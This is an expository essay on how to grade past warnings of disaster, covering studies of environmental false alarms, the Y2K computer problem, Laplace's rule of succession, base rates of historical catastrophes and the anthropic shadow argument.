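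Hansen and Tickner accept that the grading is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. They reply that they made their categories as transparent as possible so that others can repeat the work, and that with so many cases they are confident in the main finding. The point about transparency is reasonable. The number of cases does little to answer Cox, who alleges errors that all go in the same direction, because adding cases does not cancel errors of that kind.

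Still, Cox's objection mostly supports moving cases from "real" to "undecided", which would leave the number of proven false positives at four. It would weaken the separate claim that the critics were usually wrong. Even by Hansen and Tickner's own grades, only 28 of the 88 cases are plainly real risks, and more than 28 are undecided.

### Warnings on both lists

At least five warnings appear in both studies, and the studies disagree about all of them:

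| Warning | Armstrong and colleagues | Hansen and Tickner | Suggested grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Not accurate | Real risk | Averted disaster |
| Acid rain | Not accurate | Real risk | Came true in part |
| Radon and lung cancer | Not accurate | Real risk | Came true |
| Mercury in fish | Not accurate | Real risk | Undecided at low doses |
| Passive smoking | Not accurate | Real risk for lung cancer | Came true for lung cancer |

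The two teams disagree partly because they asked different questions. Green and Armstrong asked whether a forecast of catastrophe was accurate. Hansen and Tickner asked whether there was a hazard and whether people or the environment were exposed to it. Their "real risk" category includes both the loss of the ozone layer and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, so it doesn't show how large the harm is. A hazard can belong in that category even if the forecast about it was greatly exaggerated.

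In 1996 an American government research programme reported that most forests showed no known damage from acid rain. But it also found harm to sensitive spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains, and said that more forests might suffer if pollution did not fall. People who had warned that acid rain damages forests were therefore right, unless they had predicted that it would destroy most of them.

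The dispute about mercury is over low doses. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) argues that the alarm was false because the forecasters extrapolated from the known effects of high doses. The article adds that studies of people who eat a lot of fish report only benefits, including better intelligence at age four. This is a fair challenge to the extrapolation, but it doesn't settle the matter, because fish also contains nutrients and these children might have done even better without the mercury. A better test would compare children whose mothers ate equal amounts of fish containing different amounts of mercury.

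The grade for passive smoking depends on the disease. Hansen and Tickner grade lung cancer as a real risk, hearing problems as undecided, and breast cancer as a case where critics defined the risk too narrowly. Armstrong and colleagues instead give one grade for "health effects".

The grade a warning gets can depend heavily on which part of it people check. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm over the insecticide DDT after Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) included fears for both human health and other species. But they grade it as a forecast about cancer, and report that no harm to humans has come to light. Even if they are right about cancer, the warning about wildlife needs a separate grade.

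These choices greatly affect the totals. If we regrade the five shared warnings, along with leaded petrol and asbestos, as at least partly true or as averted disasters, the number of justified warnings on Green and Armstrong's list rises from 0 to 7 out of 26, or 27%. If we leave mercury undecided, the count is 6 out of the remaining 25, or 24%.

### Why neither study gives a false-alarm rate

Neither study's figure, "none of 26 alarms was accurate" or "only 4 of 88 were false", can serve as a base rate, even if every grade is correct.

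Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had already called false alarms, and found that four were false positives. This helps show how reliable the critics' claims are, but not how often regulators act on false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner don't give the total number of suspected risks that regulators acted on. Four false positives would be a rate of 4% if regulators had acted on 100 suspected risks, and 0.04% if they had acted on 10,000.

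They nevertheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that people failed to act on. That comparison needs a fair count of both, but their main collection of false negatives is an earlier European Environment Agency volume whose case studies were all examples of ignored warnings. The volume's editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. This is some evidence that clear examples are rare, but it doesn't establish how many there are.

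The definition also excludes false alarms that led to no regulation. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Several large studies found no link, and in 2004 ten of the authors withdrew their support for the findings. Vaccination rates in Britain fell in the meantime. Hansen and Tickner classed the case as an "unregulated alarm" because no government restricted the vaccine. That is appropriate in a study of regulation, but a count of how often warnings are true should treat it as a false alarm. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47 of the 88 cases, or 53%.

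Green and Armstrong's sample has other problems. They asked experts for past cases of "widespread alarm". This wording may bring false warnings to mind more readily than correct ones, because people tend to stop calling a warning an alarm once they accept the danger as real. Green and Armstrong also kept only cases with a known outcome. That makes grading easier but excludes the undecided warnings, which may differ from the rest.

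A usable rate would need a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out, such as those on the newspaper front pages suggested earlier. Graders would record the exact claim and its date before looking up the outcome. At least two people with opposing views should grade each warning and publish their disagreements. They may never agree on a case like mercury in fish, and the rate should then be a range that covers both grades.

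## Whether the year 2000 computer problem was a false alarm

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might misread the year 2000. When the date came, very little went wrong. Many people now remember the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, as a false alarm, while many of the programmers who did the repairs regard it as an averted disaster. The Australian economist John Quiggin looked back after twenty-five years in *Y2K* and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. People disagree partly because "Y2K" refers to several predictions, some more accurate than others.

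### The fault

Computer storage was very expensive in the 1960s, so programmers usually left out the century and stored 1935 as 35. Suppose a pension program subtracts a person's year of birth from the current year and pays anyone who has reached 65. For someone born on 1 January 1935, it calculates:

- in 1999: 99 − 35 = 64, which is correct
- in 2000: 00 − 35 = −35, when the correct age is 65

So the program refuses to pay the pension. The same fault can make a program read a bank card's expiry year of 2000 as 1900 and reject the card. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Martyn Thomas, 2017) gives an early case from the United States. In 1992 Mary Bandar, aged 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88" (92 − 88 = 4).

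A programmer can easily correct one such calculation by storing all four digits of the year, or by telling the program to treat low numbers as years after 2000. Finding every date in millions of lines of old code, much of it poorly documented, was hard. People also worried about embedded systems (the chips inside lifts, factory controllers and power equipment) because their software was hard to rewrite.

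### The predictions

The mildest official message came from Action 2000, a British government agency. According to the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, it told households that at worst some computers might get confused about the date. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, gave actual odds at a seminar in July 1998. As Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalled them, they were:

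- 5% for serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system
- 15% for lesser disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some parts of the country
- 60% for indirect disruption caused by business failures overseas
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy

Anderson thought this fairly typical of engineers working on the problem.

Economic forecasts were gloomier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expected significant short-term harm but was unsure how much. Edward Yardeni, chief economist at an investment bank, predicted severe economic damage. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession.

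The most extreme predictions were of "the end of the world as we know it". Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, expected the bug to sweep away modern society. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, said in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work on the bug after early 1998.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, also made conditional predictions, listing disruptions such as grounded flights that could occur "if the Year 2000 problem is not corrected" (GAO, 1998). A quiet New Year after extensive corrections doesn't refute such predictions. But officials also made forecasts about places they expected to remain unprepared. The State Department told every American embassy to be ready to support itself for 30 days, and a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers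 to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. If those places were unprepared, a quiet New Year there counts against the forecasts.

### Costs, tests and failures

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Other estimates in the report range from $134 billion to $225 billion for the United States and from $320 billion to $500 billion for the world. These figures are rough and include the cost of some new equipment that organisations would have bought later anyway.

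Repair teams found real faults before the deadline, some of them serious. In 1986 Anderson worked at a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager worked out that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. The directors refused to change the plan, and the bank later spent a large sum on the repair. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system then stopped anyone from entering or leaving, and the time clocks used for payroll also failed.

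Other tests found much less. Thomas reports that the food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers. Of these, 83 used dates, and about 4% of those 83, or around three, had a fault, though Kraft would have had to stop a production line if one of them failed. Anderson surveyed more than a hundred departments and colleges at Cambridge University, which ran everything from hospital equipment to kitchens. Some systems needed patches or replacement, but none of the faults found by that point would have seriously affected the university's work, even if ignored until January 2000.

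The forecasts for embedded chips were the least accurate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail, a figure central to the most extreme predictions. Analysts who looked at test results from the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

Hundreds of things went wrong after midnight on 31 December 1999. Joel Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, described the main American failures to Congress on behalf of the GAO. The Defense Department could not process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems, and did not fully restore the system until 3 January. Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at eight airports for up to 2 hours and 12 minutes. A fault at a bank delayed at least $50 million in Medicare payments to hospitals and nursing facilities by a day. Willemssen had no reports of Y2K errors interrupting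 power, water, telephone or banking services.

The Senate committee's list includes a 30-minute power cut in Nevada, a three-hour loss of long-distance calls in Montana, and 800 slot machines that shut down in Delaware, but the committee could not confirm that Y2K caused each incident. One of the worst cases is missing from these reviews. A column in the Gulf Times describes a medical program that had worked for a decade but began to miscalculate in January 2000, so women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

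The official lists are certainly incomplete, because organisations had no reason to publicise their mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre even though reliable news services had reported many. Still, nobody could have hidden a national power failure or a banking collapse.

### Comparing the prepared with the unprepared

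A well-prepared country would have had a quiet New Year whether the alarm was false or the preparations averted a disaster, so we have to look at those who did not prepare. If the danger was real, they should have fared much worse.

This comparison is reliable only if the unprepared had in fact made few repairs, they depended on computers about as much as the prepared did, and their failures were as likely to become known.

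Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, makes the comparison for countries and for small firms. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. People in Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. Anderson had noticed the same contrast between companies. Large British firms were spending more than £100 million each, while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, which used similar equipment, did nothing. Anderson concluded that the two groups could not both be right.

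The unprepared countries had only minor faults. In Italy, court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data. South Korean officials sent court summonses dated 1900. Americans had much the same kinds of trouble after spending $100 billion.

Small firms fared about as well. Before the New Year, surveys had shown that many of America's 23 million small businesses were not ready, and the government had expected trouble. Afterwards, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, received relatively few reports of failures. The council suggested that firms had fixed their problems quickly without telling anyone. Quiggin points out that, on this account, most small businesses had successfully used "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it.

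Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted this. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This inference is slightly too strong. If three critical failures were due, and each had a 35% chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year was 0.65³, or 27%. With twenty failures due, it was about 0.02%. The lack of reported failures in 1999 was therefore strong evidence against dozens of critical failures but not against a few. It was also weaker evidence where organisations had already repaired the systems that would fail first.

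### The replies to Quiggin

Defenders of the repairs say that the unprepared were better protected than they looked. Many of them used American or British software, which the suppliers had already corrected. Multinational companies repaired their foreign factories and helped their local partners. Motorola, for example, paid for extra support that kept paging and radio networks running in Italy (*Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*). The Senate committee added that countries that started late could use tools and experience from those that started early. It also said that it had probably underestimated how much the late starters repaired in the last two months of 1999.

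Quiggin replies that this doesn't fit the original warning that people had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy and save the money. The first point is a good argument against the warnings about embedded chips. The second is weaker, because if Italy benefited from repairs that others had paid for, not every country could have done the same.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much this protection matters. Suppose an unprepared country had an 80% chance of serious breakdowns if the danger was real and a 2% chance if it was not. A quiet New Year would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 / 98, or about 0.2, which would reduce a 50% belief in the danger to 17%. If repaired software from abroad cut the chance of breakdowns from 80% to 30%, the ratio would be 70 / 98, or about 0.7, and the belief would fall only to 42%. Ten quiet countries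 are better evidence than one, but not ten times better if they all bought software from the same suppliers.

Another reply is that the unprepared relied less on computers. Koskinen said this about developing countries in an interview republished by the Co-Intelligence Institute, and it is surely right for the poorest of them. Quiggin calls it absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that less advanced users should have suffered more, since they were more likely to have old machines running old code. The Senate committee answered that American systems were more interconnected, which is true but hardly explains why Italy had no serious trouble.

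Finally, defenders say that those who had not prepared coped by working manually or repairing faults as they appeared. Guam ran its food stamp and welfare programmes by hand because the replacement computer systems were late. Workers at a power station in Kazakhstan had to operate 250 devices per power unit by hand. This argument explains the outcome well, but defenders who make it concede much of Quiggin's case, because a danger that people can handle this way is not a catastrophe.

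Fix on failure would not have worked everywhere. Anderson's bank could not have rebuilt its accounting software in a weekend. A software engineer who had worked on hospital laboratory systems told Quiggin that their team had found faults that could have delayed urgent tests for many patients. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair in advance and that programmers in large organisations fixed plenty of real bugs. He objects to the money people spent on everything else, including checks on microwave ovens.

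### A better comparison

Italy and the United States differ in many ways besides their preparations. Two American cases come closer to a fair test, because those who prepared and those who didn't were doing the same work in the same country.

One failure affected shops that used a particular program for credit card payments. The supplier said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade. More than 7,000 small merchants did not install it, and after 1 January their systems charged customers twice, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions, or about 67 per merchant. By 19 January more than 5,800 of the merchants had fixed their systems, and a week later the two major card companies had corrected the vast majority of the charges.

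Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Most came from hospitals, doctors and other providers that had not upgraded. Medicare's contractors sent the claims back.

The fault was therefore real, and the repairs prevented it. In both cases the harm was small and easy to reverse. Neither case shows what would have happened if the card companies and Medicare had not repaired their own central computers, because the merchants and doctors were relying on those computers to catch their mistakes.

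### Spending as a precaution

Companies don't usually waste billions, but they may have spent that much as a precaution, so the spending alone doesn't show that the danger was real. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) explain the spending as an application of the precautionary principle. They noticed that there was little discussion afterwards of whether it had been justified. The usual answer was that it was worth it "just to be on the safe side", and that it had also paid for better computer systems. They found this use of the principle surprising because the governments and corporations that championed it routinely oppose precaution on environmental problems such as global warming.

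If the spending was a precaution, it shows that people took the risk seriously, but not that the risk was high. Quiggin adds that the incentives all favoured spending. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit if that worked and a lot of blame if it didn't, and in English-speaking countries the company might also be sued. Spending too much carried almost no risk for the manager. So we would expect heavy spending even if the danger was modest.

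The precaution could still have been reasonable on what people knew in 1998, as the Senate committee thought, but that doesn't affect the grade.

### Self-defeating prophecies and the preparedness paradox

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction can change the events it describes. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become steadily poorer. Socialist campaigning helped to spread trade unions, which slowed or stopped the process Marx predicted. A prediction that prevents its own fulfilment is called a self-defeating prophecy. A prediction can also help to fulfil itself. In 1999 the Senate committee warned that a loss of public faith in banks could throw the economy into turmoil even without major computer failures.

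When a warning prompts preparations that prevent the predicted harm, people tend to conclude that the warning was foolish. This is called the preparedness paradox. A US Treasury official complained to Nextgov (2007) that "the objective was to have nothing happen", and that when nothing happened, people called it hype. Koskinen said that the only way to be a hero would have been to let half the world stop and then start it again (American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality*).

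The paradox is real, but people can use it to defend a false warning as well as a true one. Quiggin observed that supporters of the repairs could always credit them for the absence of problems. Koskinen did this in January 2000, when he took the quiet New Year as a sign that the repairs had worked. That inference is invalid on its own, because someone who warned of an imaginary computer bug and persuaded everyone to install a useless patch would see the same result.

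A defender of a warning can avoid this problem by saying in advance who is unprotected and what will happen to them. The Y2K officials did so when they named Italy and small businesses. But these forecasts failed, and the preparedness paradox can't excuse them, because the officials believed that Italy and the small businesses had not prepared. They can still argue that they were wrong about this, but they need evidence of repairs beyond the fact that Italy was fine, such as suppliers' records of which Italian customers had received corrected software.

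### The grades

On the six-grade scheme, the main predictions come out as follows:

| Prediction | Grade | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired systems will produce wrong bills, payments and dates | Came true | Very high |
| Local power, water or telephone services will fail | Undecided | The reported outages were brief, and nobody confirmed the cause of each |
| The central computers of banks and governments will fail if nobody repairs them | Averted disaster | High that many would have failed, low on how long the disruption would have lasted |
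| Unprepared small firms will fail in large numbers | False alarm | High |
| Unprepared countries will lose essential services | False alarm | Moderate, because repairs made elsewhere gave them some protection |
| There will be a worldwide recession if nobody makes repairs | Undecided | Low either way |
| Embedded chips will fail together and bring down modern society | False alarm | Very high |

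The third grade is based on evidence from before the deadline, such as the bank's accounting software, and on the scale of the work. The GAO reports that 21% of the US government's most important systems were ready for 2000 in May 1997, and 99.9% were ready in December 1999. The recession is harder to grade. Yardeni's forecast of severe damage failed, but he was forecasting what would happen with repairs already under way, and nobody observed what would have happened without them.

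We could be more confident if someone had evaluated the repairs properly. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its official report was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. Most of those who judged the work a success, including Koskinen, Thomas and the Senate committee, had helped to run or promote it, while Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen. A neutral team could have run a random sample of unrepaired programs on isolated machines with the clocks set forward, and recorded how many failed, how badly, and how long each took to fix.

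## Turning the record into a starting probability

Suppose someone has graded 100 past warnings and found that all of them were false alarms. The starting probability that the next warning is right must still be above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so if we started from the observed rate of 0 out of 100, the odds would stay at zero whatever the evidence, even if the predicted asteroid were visible overhead. We therefore need a rule that turns a record with no successes into a small probability above zero.

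### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found such a rule in the 18th century, while asking how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that before we see any cases, the unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *k* of *n* predictions have then come true, the probability that the next one will is:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

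This is the rule of succession. We can derive it without calculus by imagining balls dropped at random on a line one metre long:

1. Drop a marker ball. Its distance from the left end, in metres, is the unknown success rate.
2. Drop another ball for each prediction. The prediction comes true if its ball lands to the left of the marker. If the marker is at 0.3, this happens 30% of the time.
3. After *n* predictions there are *n* + 1 balls on the line, and they divide it into *n* + 2 gaps.
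4. If we know only the order of the balls and not their positions, the next ball is equally likely to land in any of the gaps.
5. If *k* predictions came true, *k* balls lie to the left of the marker, so *k* + 1 of the gaps do too. The chance that the next ball lands in one of them is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For 100 predictions that all failed, the rule gives 1/102, or 0.98%.

Laplace's prior is Beta(1, 1), one of the beta distributions used earlier to combine classes. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary true warning and one imaginary false one to the record. Statisticians often use Beta(0.5, 0.5) instead, which gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 1 and makes the estimate 0.5/101, or 0.50%.

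Small changes in the grading have a large effect on the estimates. If the question is whether the danger was real, a warning about a real danger that was averted counts as a success. Regrading one of the 100 warnings this way raises the first estimate to 2/102 (2.0%) and the second to 1.5/101 (1.5%). If five of the warnings are undecided, Laplace's rule gives anything from 0.98% to 6/102 (5.9%), depending on how they turn out.

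### Copies of the same idea

Both calculations assume the 100 predictions are independent, which they probably aren't. If ten preachers take the same date from the same misreading of the Book of Daniel, all ten will be wrong for the same reason, and their failures should count as one piece of evidence.

If the 100 predictions are copies of only ten independent ideas, the record counts as ten failures, and the estimates rise to 1/12 (8.3%) and 0.5/11 (4.5%).

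Real predictions usually fall somewhere between perfect copies and independent tests. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which replaces the number of cases with an effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for perfect copies. For 100 predictions in ten groups of ten, the approximate results are:

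| Correlation within a group | Effective number | Estimate with Beta(1, 1) | Estimate with Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 0.2 | 36 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |

A defender of a new warning can claim the 8.3% only if the warning rests on an eleventh idea that is independent of the other ten. If it repeats an old idea, such as by taking a new date from the Book of Daniel, the earlier failures count against it much more heavily than any of these figures reflect. A sceptic who thinks all doomsday warnings come from the same taste for stories about the end would treat every new warning as a repeat.

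### Why the prior matters so much

Because none of the 100 warnings came true, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The numerator consists entirely of imaginary successes added by the prior, so Beta(1, 1) gives an estimate about twice that of Beta(0.5, 0.5), and a prior such as Beta(0.01, 0.99) would reduce it to about 0.01%. If 10 of the warnings had come true, the choice of prior would hardly matter, since Beta(1, 1) would give 10.8% and Beta(0.5, 0.5) would give 10.4%.

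We can see the same problem by asking how probable 100 failures in a row would be at different success rates:

| True success rate | Chance of 100 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% |

The record of 100 failed predictions is strong evidence against a success rate of 5%. It is almost useless for distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, since we would expect 100 failures at either rate. The usual 95% upper limit for an event that has never happened in *n* independent trials is about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 predictions. If the predictions rest on only ten independent ideas, the exact limit is about 26%.

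So a sceptic with this record can fairly say that the success rate is probably below 3%. Anyone who says it is one in a million is relying on something other than the record, most likely a view about how the world works. That may be reasonable. Laplace said that someone who understands what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident of the next sunrise than his rule implies. But a sceptic who relies on such a view is arguing from a mechanism, and has to defend it just as the other side must defend theirs.

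Both standard priors also start too high for predictions of human extinction. Before any cases are in, each gives an untested prediction a 50% chance of coming true. They are more sensible for warnings of ordinary disasters, where a long record of failures is less reassuring than it looks. After 100 failures, Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 warnings will come true, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives about 29%.

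### Good alarms also produce mostly failures

When a danger is rare, a long run of failed warnings doesn't show that the people giving them have no skill.

Suppose that 1 suspected danger in 1,000 is real. Suppose also that the people who issue warnings are quite good at it, and flag 90% of the real dangers and only 10% of the unreal ones. Out of 100,000 suspected dangers, the results are:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
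|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unreal dangers | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Share that is real | 0.89% | 0.011% | 0.1% |

Of the 10,080 warnings, 99.1% are false, but a warning still raises the probability that a danger is real about ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.89%. A danger with a warning is about eighty times as likely to be real as one without. Real dangers draw a warning 90% of the time and unreal ones 10% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.89%.

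If another group flagged 10% of all dangers at random, 99.9% of its warnings would be false, compared with 99.1% for the skilled group. A record of 100 warnings is far too short to distinguish the two. The skilled group would have 100 false warnings in a row about 41% of the time, and the random group about 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 2.2 in favor of the random group, so someone who initially thought the two groups were equally likely should still see a 31% chance that the warnings came from the skilled group.

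Even so, any particular warning has less than a 1% chance of being right. Someone defending a new warning can't multiply the success rate of past warnings by nine just because someone has issued it. Every case in the record had a warning, so the 0.89% success rate already includes that effect.

Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) is about people who reassure us that nothing is wrong. In one story, a security guard checks noises at night and always finds that it was the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would do the job just as well. In another, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's experts study the lava and sometimes worry, while others secretly rely on a rock with a message that the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes false alarms and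 promotes the confident experts, so after five hundred years only those who rely on the rock are left, and the volcano erupts.

The story's numbers are quite realistic. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of none in 500 years is about 61%, so the followers of the rock would probably have a perfect record.

Ordinary measures of accuracy do little to correct this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 or 0), so a lower score is better. In the example of the 100,000 dangers, someone who always answers 0% scores 0.00100. A skilled forecaster who answers 0.89% for flagged dangers and 0.011% for the rest scores 0.00099, which is less than 1% better. If the same forecaster instead gives every flagged danger 100%, the score is 0.1, a hundred times worse than always answering 0%. People who are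 good at spotting danger can therefore badly damage their scores by overstating their warnings.

Alexander also warns against counting evidence twice. If the record makes you 99.9% sure nothing will happen, and several experts then tell you they agree, you might become 99.999% sure. But if the experts were relying only on the same record, you should have stayed at 99.9%, because the problem of copies applies to reassurances too.

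The essay is a good argument against treating a perfect record as a sign of skill, but it gives no reason to think that any real group of worriers resembles the honest experts. Alexander stipulates that the lava and the smell of sulphur carry subtle signs of an eruption. If those signs meant nothing, the rock's forecast would be the best on the island. We would have to find out whether real dangers follow warnings more often than they follow silence. We can't learn this from a list of failed warnings, because it leaves out the dangers nobody warned about.

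### Counting catastrophes directly

We can avoid the question of who is a good forecaster by counting catastrophes, whether or not anyone predicted them. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt did this with Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time.

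Steinhardt also made a stricter list of events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. The 17 events are eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Among events at least this severe, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed. Catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity should therefore be about a tenth as common, at 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance in the next 25 years.

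These figures are much less reassuring than a record of failed predictions. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a decade is about 18%. That is the starting probability for someone who predicts only that something will kill 1% of humanity in the next ten years, even if all the earlier prophets were wrong about the date and the cause.

The count has some problems. The lists include more catastrophes from the 1500s onwards, and more again in the 1900s. Steinhardt thinks this is largely because people kept better records, since even famines seem to become more common when improving technology should have made them rarer. But the world has been unusually calm since about 1960. He counted nine famines and five major wars above the 0.1% threshold in the first half of the 20th century, but only one of each in the second half. Better food production probably explains the fall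 in famines and may well last. He is less confident that the fall in wars will last, because he attributes it to American dominance, which he thinks may be ending.

Sixty years without one of the largest events is weak evidence that their rate has changed. If the rate were still 2% a year, there would be a 30% chance of a gap that long.

It is also hard to decide how much of the total rate to assign to a warning about one cause, because many catastrophes had several. Famine helped to start the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China, and drought, famine and disease then killed many of the victims. This is harder still when the warning is about a new technology. Steinhardt observes that people have invented a great many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, so the arrival of another should not move us far from the base rate. But this is another count of zero, with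 the weakness of all such counts. Steinhardt suggests asking whether the new threat shares properties with the things that did cause catastrophes, such as a disease's ability to copy itself, which is a question about mechanisms.

### The survivorship effect

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the survivorship effect makes us underestimate the most destructive dangers when we judge them by history. They used a simple model of a single possible catastrophe in the past:

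- *P* is the probability that the catastrophe happens.
- *Q* is the probability that humanity survives if it does.

There are three possible outcomes. The catastrophe doesn't happen (probability 1 − *P*), it happens and people survive (*PQ*), or it happens and nobody survives. We exist, so we can rule out the third outcome. The probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist, is then:

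P(event | we exist) = *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Ćirković and colleagues considered a giant volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening (*P* = 0.5) and a 10% chance that people survive it (*Q* = 0.1). Among 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 with people, and 50 of them, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, 5.5 times as high. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. For events certain to kill everyone, they concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

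They applied this mainly to natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, when scientists estimate the danger from traces left on Earth. Other evidence can avoid the effect. For example, astronomers can use telescopes to count asteroids near Earth instead of counting craters.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had already looked for a way around the effect in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), which deals with events that could destroy the Earth or even the observable universe. They used the date the Earth formed. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because planets that formed late would rarely last long enough to produce any. The Earth formed fairly late, so these events are probably rare.

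### The objection and the replies

The formula of Ćirković and colleagues correctly gives the chance that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past, given a known *P*. The critics object that we need to do the reverse and estimate *P* from what we find in the past.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford explains the difference by imagining a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But the blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly, so these people should not raise their estimates. Once they have counted the past catastrophes, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the rate. Crisford argues that the same is true of our own survival.

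A numerical example shows how the effects cancel. Suppose *P* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05, *Q* is 0.1, and we find no past eruptions.

| | If *P* = 0.5 | If *P* = 0.05 | Probability that *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | | 50% |
| Chance that we exist | 0.55 | 0.955 | 37% |
| Chance of no past eruption, given that we exist | 0.909 | 0.995 | 34% |

We get the same 34% if we ignore our existence and use only the probability of no eruption, which is 0.5 in one case and 0.95 in the other. Someone who takes survival for granted skips the second row, so their estimate falls only from 50% to 48%, and they wrongly conclude that a quiet past is almost no evidence.

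The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reached the same conclusion and called the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who both study the history of eruptions on Earth. Jill would still be alive if an eruption had killed everybody on Earth, so the survivorship effect can't apply to her, and she can estimate the danger from the record in the usual way. But Jack knows all the same facts about the Earth as Jill does. He differs only in knowing "I am Jack" instead of "I am Jill", and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

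Defenders of the effect reply that Jack could not have observed anything else. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this reply to a commenter who had compared survival to the colour of a tile. A person can see a tile whether it is blue or red, but nobody can see their own extinction. Thomas answers that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence.

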